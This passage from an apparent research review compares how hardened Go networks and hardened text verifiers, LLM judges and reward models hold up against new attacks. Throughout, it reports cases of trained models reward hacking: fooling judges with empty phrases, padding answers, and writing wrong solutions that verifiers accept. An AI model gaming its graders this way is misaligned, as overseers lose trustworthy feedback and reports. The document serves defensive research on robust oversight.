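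Such errors are common enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 problems, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. The problems included statements that were vacuously true, like the one above, and others that couldn't be proved at all. Using a model to translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements makes the process depend on a learned component again. The Go players who objected to the pass attack had a similar complaint about the scoring rules.

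*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues, which are learned provers that have to convince a fixed, hand-specified verifier. The verifier must be sound against every possible prover, so training affects only how often the model proves a correct answer. A badly trained model is inconvenient but safe, because it will fail to convince the verifier.

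Exact checking also makes a better training signal. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained the same model against several verifiers while an exact one measured its true score. Training against the exact verifier raised that score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 on new problems. Against a more lenient verifier, the model learned to pad its answers, and its score from that verifier reached 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667. A third verifier checked only the final decision and almost immediately gave every answer full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps.

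But a checker can be exact and still check the wrong thing. On a logic benchmark covered by Gupta and Joshi, models were meant to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether they had labelled the examples correctly. Some models learned to list the labels without finding a rule. Many arguments that people would like to check, such as those about whether a plan is wise, can't be stated in Lean.

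### Does a weak helper endanger training or only slow it?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 post from the research group FAR AI, argued that many AI safety plans rely on helper models to train or check a main model. If the helper is easy to exploit, the main model can learn to exploit it instead of doing what people want. The post rated this risk as high when the helper's score is the training signal, as in training on a learned reward model or by debate, and lower when the helper only audits a finished model, because the model isn't trained against it.

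Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disagreed in comments under that post and later under the article by Gleave and colleagues. He argued, as described earlier, that a weak reward model only means people have to correct it more often. For example, if a model starts giving answers with fake citations because the reward model scores them highly, people can mark those answers down. The reward model only has to be right about the answers the current model gives before the next batch of human judgements arrives.

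Greenblatt believed that training with human feedback already used data efficiently enough to be commercially popular, and that it was becoming more efficient with larger models. Anyone worried about data efficiency could work on improving it directly. He thought similar reasoning applied to debate and other schemes in which AI systems help oversee each other.

Gleave worried about how many corrections a reward model would need. Deliberate adversarial training had left models vulnerable, and he saw no reason why the incidental corrections in human feedback would do better. If people had to correct almost every exploit separately, they might as well judge the answers themselves, without a reward model.

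In a scenario he found especially plausible, developers start with a harmless model and want it to become much better than people at some task. That takes long training, and fresh human judgements for all of it would cost too much, so they rely on the reward model, and the main model learns to exploit it.

To reduce the danger, Gleave also suggested returning the main model to an earlier checkpoint whenever people correct the reward model, then repeating that stretch of training. The main model would then keep nothing it had learned from the exploit. He expected this to be slower than normal training, and thought the slowdown might be a good measure of how much the reward model's weakness matters.

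A later case fits Greenblatt's account. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a test for AI agents, reports that an agent in training learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model judging it. The exploit stopped after the developers added a check on style. But this exploit was easy to notice, because the outputs looked nothing like a sensible answer.

An argument whose error nobody can see would not produce such a correction. Greenblatt granted that his account needs people who are hard to fool. Gleave's objection about tasks too complex for people to judge therefore seems right, at least for questions whose answers nobody can check later by other means. Greenblatt's account is more convincing where reliable answers keep arriving, as in school mathematics.

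The harm a single mistake could do also matters. Greenblatt said he had been assuming that no single mistake would be very harmful. A reward model that wrongly approves one answer in a thousand may do little harm in training, where other feedback can outweigh the error. But one wrong approval may do serious harm if a verifier decides whether to allow an irreversible action.

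## What happened when hardened text verifiers met new attacks

Several teams have hardened a model that judges text and then attacked it again. Some judges score solutions to maths problems, and some compare an answer with a reference answer and reply yes or no. Others are reward models, which learn from pairs of answers to give a higher score to the one people preferred. Hardening usually worked well against the attacks in the training data. Results against new attacks varied a lot, partly because some researchers attacked much harder than others.

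Hardening can make a judge too strict, so how often it rejects right answers also matters. Reward models only rank answers, so their developers usually check how often the model still ranks the better answer higher in ordinary pairs.

### Ten fixed strings

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe an attack they found by accident. They were training a language model on reasoning problems, with a larger model judging whether each answer matched the reference. The trained model's answers shrank to a few words of empty introduction, and the judge kept accepting them. The researchers then tried single symbols and stock phrases on other judges, which produced the high error rate for Llama-3-70B mentioned earlier.

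To harden a judge, researchers took 160,000 labelled answers that another team had used to train one and added 20,000 that contained only the first sentence of a solution. They labelled all the added answers as wrong, because a first sentence typically introduces the solution without solving any of the problem. They then tested the new judge with ten strings that did not appear in the added data.

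| Judge with 7 billion parameters | Average false acceptances | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| no training as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| trained on the 160,000 answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| trained on those and the 20,000 first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training as a judge, and hardening removed most of the remaining errors. A hardened judge with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse, averaging 0.8%.

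Zhao and colleagues measured overall accuracy rather than how often the judge rejects correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on a hard benchmark and fell from 95.0% to 94.5% on an easier one. Its agreement with human graders hardly changed, so it probably didn't become much stricter.

But in these tests, the researchers chose the ten strings in advance and did not train an attacker against the finished judges. The near-zero error rates therefore show only that the judges resist a fixed attack.

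### New strings found on other judges

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched automatically for more short, natural-looking strings that make a judge accept a wrong answer. They ran the search on six general-purpose language models, then tried the strings on specialised judges, including Zhao and colleagues' hardened judge and the earlier one trained only on the 160,000 answers.

The table gives the percentage of questions on which at least one string fooled the judge.

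| Question set | Known strings, before hardening | Known strings, after | New strings, before hardening | New strings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| MATH | 0.55 | 0.00 | 10.77 | 9.63 |
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.18 | 8.86 |
| MultiRLVR | 0.63 | 0.02 | 2.48 | 2.33 |

The new set is much larger than ten strings, so its figures would be higher even if each string were no better than the old ones. The fairer comparison is between the same strings before and after hardening. The 20,000 extra examples removed nearly all the remaining errors on the known strings but made almost no difference to the new ones. (This assumes that Li and colleagues tested the smaller of the two hardened judges, which shares its base model with the earlier one.)

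This looks a lot like what happened to the first hardened KataGo networks, but the failure is milder. When the researchers added the new strings to a real wrong solution instead of using them as the whole answer, both judges rejected the result every time. A model in training would have to stop writing solutions altogether to exploit the weakness, although this did happen in Zhao and colleagues' failed run.

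The strings also came from other models, so the attack was new, but nobody had adapted it to the hardened judge. An adapted attack might have done better, though not necessarily with this search method. When Li and colleagues ran their search directly on Omni-Judge, a specialised judge of maths answers, they found only 35 strings that truly fooled it, each on a single question.

#### Variety in the training data

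Li and colleagues then hardened Omni-Judge themselves, using 10,000 examples, half of them correct answers. When they sampled strings for the training naively from the pool they had found, the false acceptance rate on that pool fell from 99.1% to zero. They also held out 572 strings from other families of models, on which the rate was 30.4% before hardening and 32.25% after.

Sorting the training strings into nine kinds and drawing from every kind worked much better. False acceptances of the 572 strings fell to 10.0%, and the rate was 12.3% on 3,954 newly discovered strings. Training on only Zhao and colleagues' ten strings gave 15%, which was also better than naive sampling from the much larger pool. As in Go, having many examples didn't help much if they were too similar.

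The judge with naive sampling still accepted at least 99.92% of correct answers. However, those answers had the same format as the ones in its training data, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it would accept correct answers in other formats.

### New kinds of attack

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether hardening against one kind of attack helps against others. They hardened reward models with 3 billion parameters in several ways, then ran a new attack against each one. The attack took answers that people had rejected and edited them for up to 512 steps, until the reward model preferred them to the better answer.

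Three attacks each used a different kind of edit: simple changes to letters and words, swaps guided by the reward model's internal calculations, and natural-looking replacements suggested by another language model. A fourth attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeded if the answer's score rose at all.

| Hardened against | Simple changes | Guided swaps | Natural replacements | Inserted sentence |
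|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| simple changes | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| several attacks at once | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Hardening usually helped most against the attack it targeted and somewhat against others. For example, training on simple changes also made guided swaps less successful. No model had trained on natural replacements, and that attack still succeeded at least 96% of the time against every model.

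Natural replacements did need more steps against the model hardened in several ways, averaging 83 compared with 49 before hardening (counting each failure as 512 steps). Tamber and colleagues note that allowing fewer steps would have made their models look misleadingly robust.

The success rates may be slightly too high, because nobody rechecked the edited answers and some replacements could have improved them. The test used only pairs that every model had ranked correctly before the attack, so the failures aren't mistakes the models were already making.

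The hardened models remained about as good at ordinary ranking, with average accuracy of 63.3% before hardening and 62.9% after the combined training. Tamber and colleagues saw a worse side effect in rerankers, which put search results in order. Training rerankers against inserted text made them slightly easier to fool with simple changes, guided swaps and natural replacements.

### New attackers trained against the hardened judge

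A few teams have trained new attackers against a hardened judge of text, as the Go researchers did with KataGo, and their results disagree.

#### Verifiers of school maths

Kirchner and colleagues' experiment was the closest in design to the Go experiments. They retrained the verifier in rounds on solutions from earlier provers, starting it from the same point each time. They then trained separate attackers against the verifiers from five rounds. All the models came from the GPT-4 family.

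These attackers shared no weights with the helpful prover, and each used one of three reward rules. Under the first, the reward was just the verifier's score. Under the other two, it also depended on whether the solution was wrong. One of these gave more weight to being convincing, and the other to being wrong. The score-only attacker succeeded if fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. The others succeeded if at least 95% of their solutions were wrong and those scored as well as the helpful prover's correct solutions.

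The results depended on the verifier's size. Against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's training compute, no attacker found an exploit in any version after the first within 8,000 training steps. Against verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute, two of the three attackers kept finding exploits until round 4, though attacks generally took longer in later rounds.

In the main training method, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

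The results for the mid-sized verifiers are the best evidence in this report that hardening can work against a new attacker. Unlike the Go networks, these verifiers resisted opponents trained specifically to fool them. But 8,000 steps may not have been enough to find a working attack, and in Go some attacks suddenly started working after long periods without progress. Kirchner and colleagues say their attacks are far from a complete test. School maths is also an easy case because its solutions are fairly standard and every answer has a reliable label.

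The paper doesn't report a rate of wrongly rejected solutions, because its verifiers rank solutions and have no fixed pass mark. Instead, it tests each verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and checks whether the one scored highest is right. The top-scored solution was right more often in later rounds, so the verifiers did not become robust just by giving everything a low score.

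The wrong solutions that fooled the verifiers became subtler. Early ones often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might have a single error in turning the words of a problem into an equation. People working under a time limit also found the later ones harder to judge, although this finding comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

#### Reward models attacked over two rounds

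Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write bad answers that a reward model scores highly. Nobody had labelled these answers, so they used a second reward model to help find bad ones. The attacker tried to maximise

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

while keeping *R*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*) above the average score for ordinary answers. Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the attacker's answer, *R*<sub>1</sub> is the score from the reward model under attack, *R*<sub>2</sub> is the score from the second one, and *λ* sets how much the second score counts.

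The attack worked on three leading reward models of the time. Human judges confirmed that it succeeded 100% of the time on one with 27 billion parameters, 83% on one with 70 billion and 79% on one with 340 billion. The first model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the second failed to penalize nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the third scored answers without punctuation too highly.

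Bukharin and colleagues hardened their own 8-billion-parameter reward model, rather than those three, by adding about 1,000 pairs to its training data. In each pair, an ordinary answer was the better one and an attacker's answer the worse one. They retrained the reward model from scratch, trained an attacker against the new version, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Accuracy on ordinary pairs rose from 83.3% to 84.0%.

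The same cycle ran for nine rounds in Go, and the last attacker still won. One possible reason for the difference is that the attackers used against the text verifiers were trained with less compute. Each took about 12 hours on 16 Nvidia A100 chips, or eight chip-days. The successful attack on a hardened KataGo that used the least compute took 211 GPU-days, on top of the compute already spent on an earlier attack. The A100 is faster than the V100 in the Go figures, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

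The attack also can't find an answer that fools both reward models, because it requires a low score from the second one, a limitation Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. After hardening, the two models could share the remaining weaknesses, in which case the attack would fail even though the hardened model was still easy to fool.

Bukharin and colleagues also used the hardened reward model to train ordinary language models. These models stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many training steps as models trained with a normal reward model. This is useful, but it seems to delay the decline rather than fully prevent it. Adding more than about 1,000 attack examples made the trained models worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

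#### Training against a hardened yes-or-no judge

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on a judge with 30 billion parameters. They trained models to produce answers it would accept on two sets of maths problems, with ten runs on each set for each version of the judge. With the original judge, training collapsed into exploiting false acceptances in five of the ten runs on one set and three of the ten on the other, but this never happened with the hardened judge.

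The trained models had no access to the attack strings and had to find any weakness themselves, which makes the result more convincing than a test on a fixed list. Their true accuracy was also higher with the hardened judge (19.0% versus 15.4%), so the judge wasn't just rejecting everything.

However, even with the original judge, more than half the runs had no collapse. Ten runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate of about one in four. The training also rewarded the models for any approved answer, including correct ones. An attacker rewarded specifically for wrong answers would search harder for the remaining weaknesses.

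Tamber and colleagues ran a related test with 8-billion-parameter reward models. In comparisons scored by a language model, answers from models trained with the hardened reward model won 46.3% of the time, answers from models trained with the normal one won 42.6%, and the rest were ties. This benefit is small, and the test doesn't show whether a deliberate attack could still exploit the hardened reward model.

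#### A retrained reward model that failed again

The result most similar to the Go findings comes from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained language models to act as counsellors or write short stories, using reward models as the only guide to quality, and tracked quality separately on benchmarks. If the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score fell, they concluded that the language model was exploiting the reward model.

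In the counselling task, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In the creative writing task, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

The researchers collected the habits that the reward model seemed to encourage and retrained it on about 15,000 pairs of answers illustrating those habits. A model trained against the new version exploited it again, mostly in different ways.

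So training on known exploits stopped many of them but left others easy to find, as it did in KataGo. It's harder than in Go to tell whether the new exploits came from the same underlying error. A person can see that two Go attacks both capture rings, but there is no obvious way to decide whether two bad writing habits have a common cause. The failures are also less clear-cut than losing a game. One reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless, but the trained model keeps starting replies that way, which is a problem.

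The reward models in this experiment learned from people's preferences rather than from correct answers. That might explain why they did worse than Kirchner and colleagues' maths verifiers, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Baldo and colleagues had more success with a judge that changes during training. Every five training steps, a separate language model looks at recent answers and writes penalties for habits the reward model seems to encourage. Another model then checks every new answer for those habits and subtracts points when it finds them.

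| Task | Training signal | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| counselling | reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| counselling | with changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| creative writing | reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| creative writing | with changing penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

This resembles the proposal in Go to let the victim adapt while the attacker is still learning. It works here because the developer runs the whole training process and can read every answer. As in Go, it wouldn't stop an outsider with a private copy. The scores still fell a little from their best values, though part of the drop could be chance variation between checkpoints.

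Most of the successful attackers of hardened KataGo networks started from a finished attack on an earlier version of the network, but no attacker reported in these text experiments started that way. Both Kirchner et al. and Bukharin et al. started theirs from ordinary language models, so nobody knows whether their judges would also resist an attacker already trained to beat an earlier version of the judge.

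### Graders of proofs and reasoning steps

Proof graders resemble judges of arguments more than most of the models above do, because they have to find mistakes in long reasoning. There is less evidence about how they perform after hardening.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested how well 20 leading language models grade proofs from the US mathematical olympiad, some with deliberately inserted errors. The models fell short of expert agreement. The paper also introduces TROJAN, a method that generates flawed proofs to test and fine-tune graders. Its conclusions report that fine-tuning improved agreement with expert marks, but they report no attack retrained against the fine-tuned graders. Good results on proofs from the same generator would show only that a grader can recognise that generator's mistakes.

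*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator and a grader against each other, in alternation, on single reasoning steps. The generator gets 1 point for a wrong step that the grader accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the grader catches, and −1 for a correct step. The grader gets its reward for classifying steps accurately.

This gives the grader a supply of new mistakes, but a fixed program has to decide which steps are wrong by comparing details such as names, numbers and the order of operations with a reference solution. A correct step that takes an unusual route could get the wrong label, which might teach the grader to reject valid reasoning. Testing the finished grader would also require a newly trained generator.

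An attacker's success also depends on what it knows. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) measured this for verifiers that check AI agents' work on command-line tasks. Against the hardened verifiers, an attacker based on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 5.2% of attempts when it had only hints, but in 63.1% when it knew how the verifier worked. These verifiers appear to be ordinary programs rather than learned judges, so the results don't directly test the inference from Go.

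The attacker used during hardening also needed knowledge of the verifier. When the researchers hid the verifier from this attacker, the informed attacker's success rate against the finished verifier rose from 63.1% to 91.2%.
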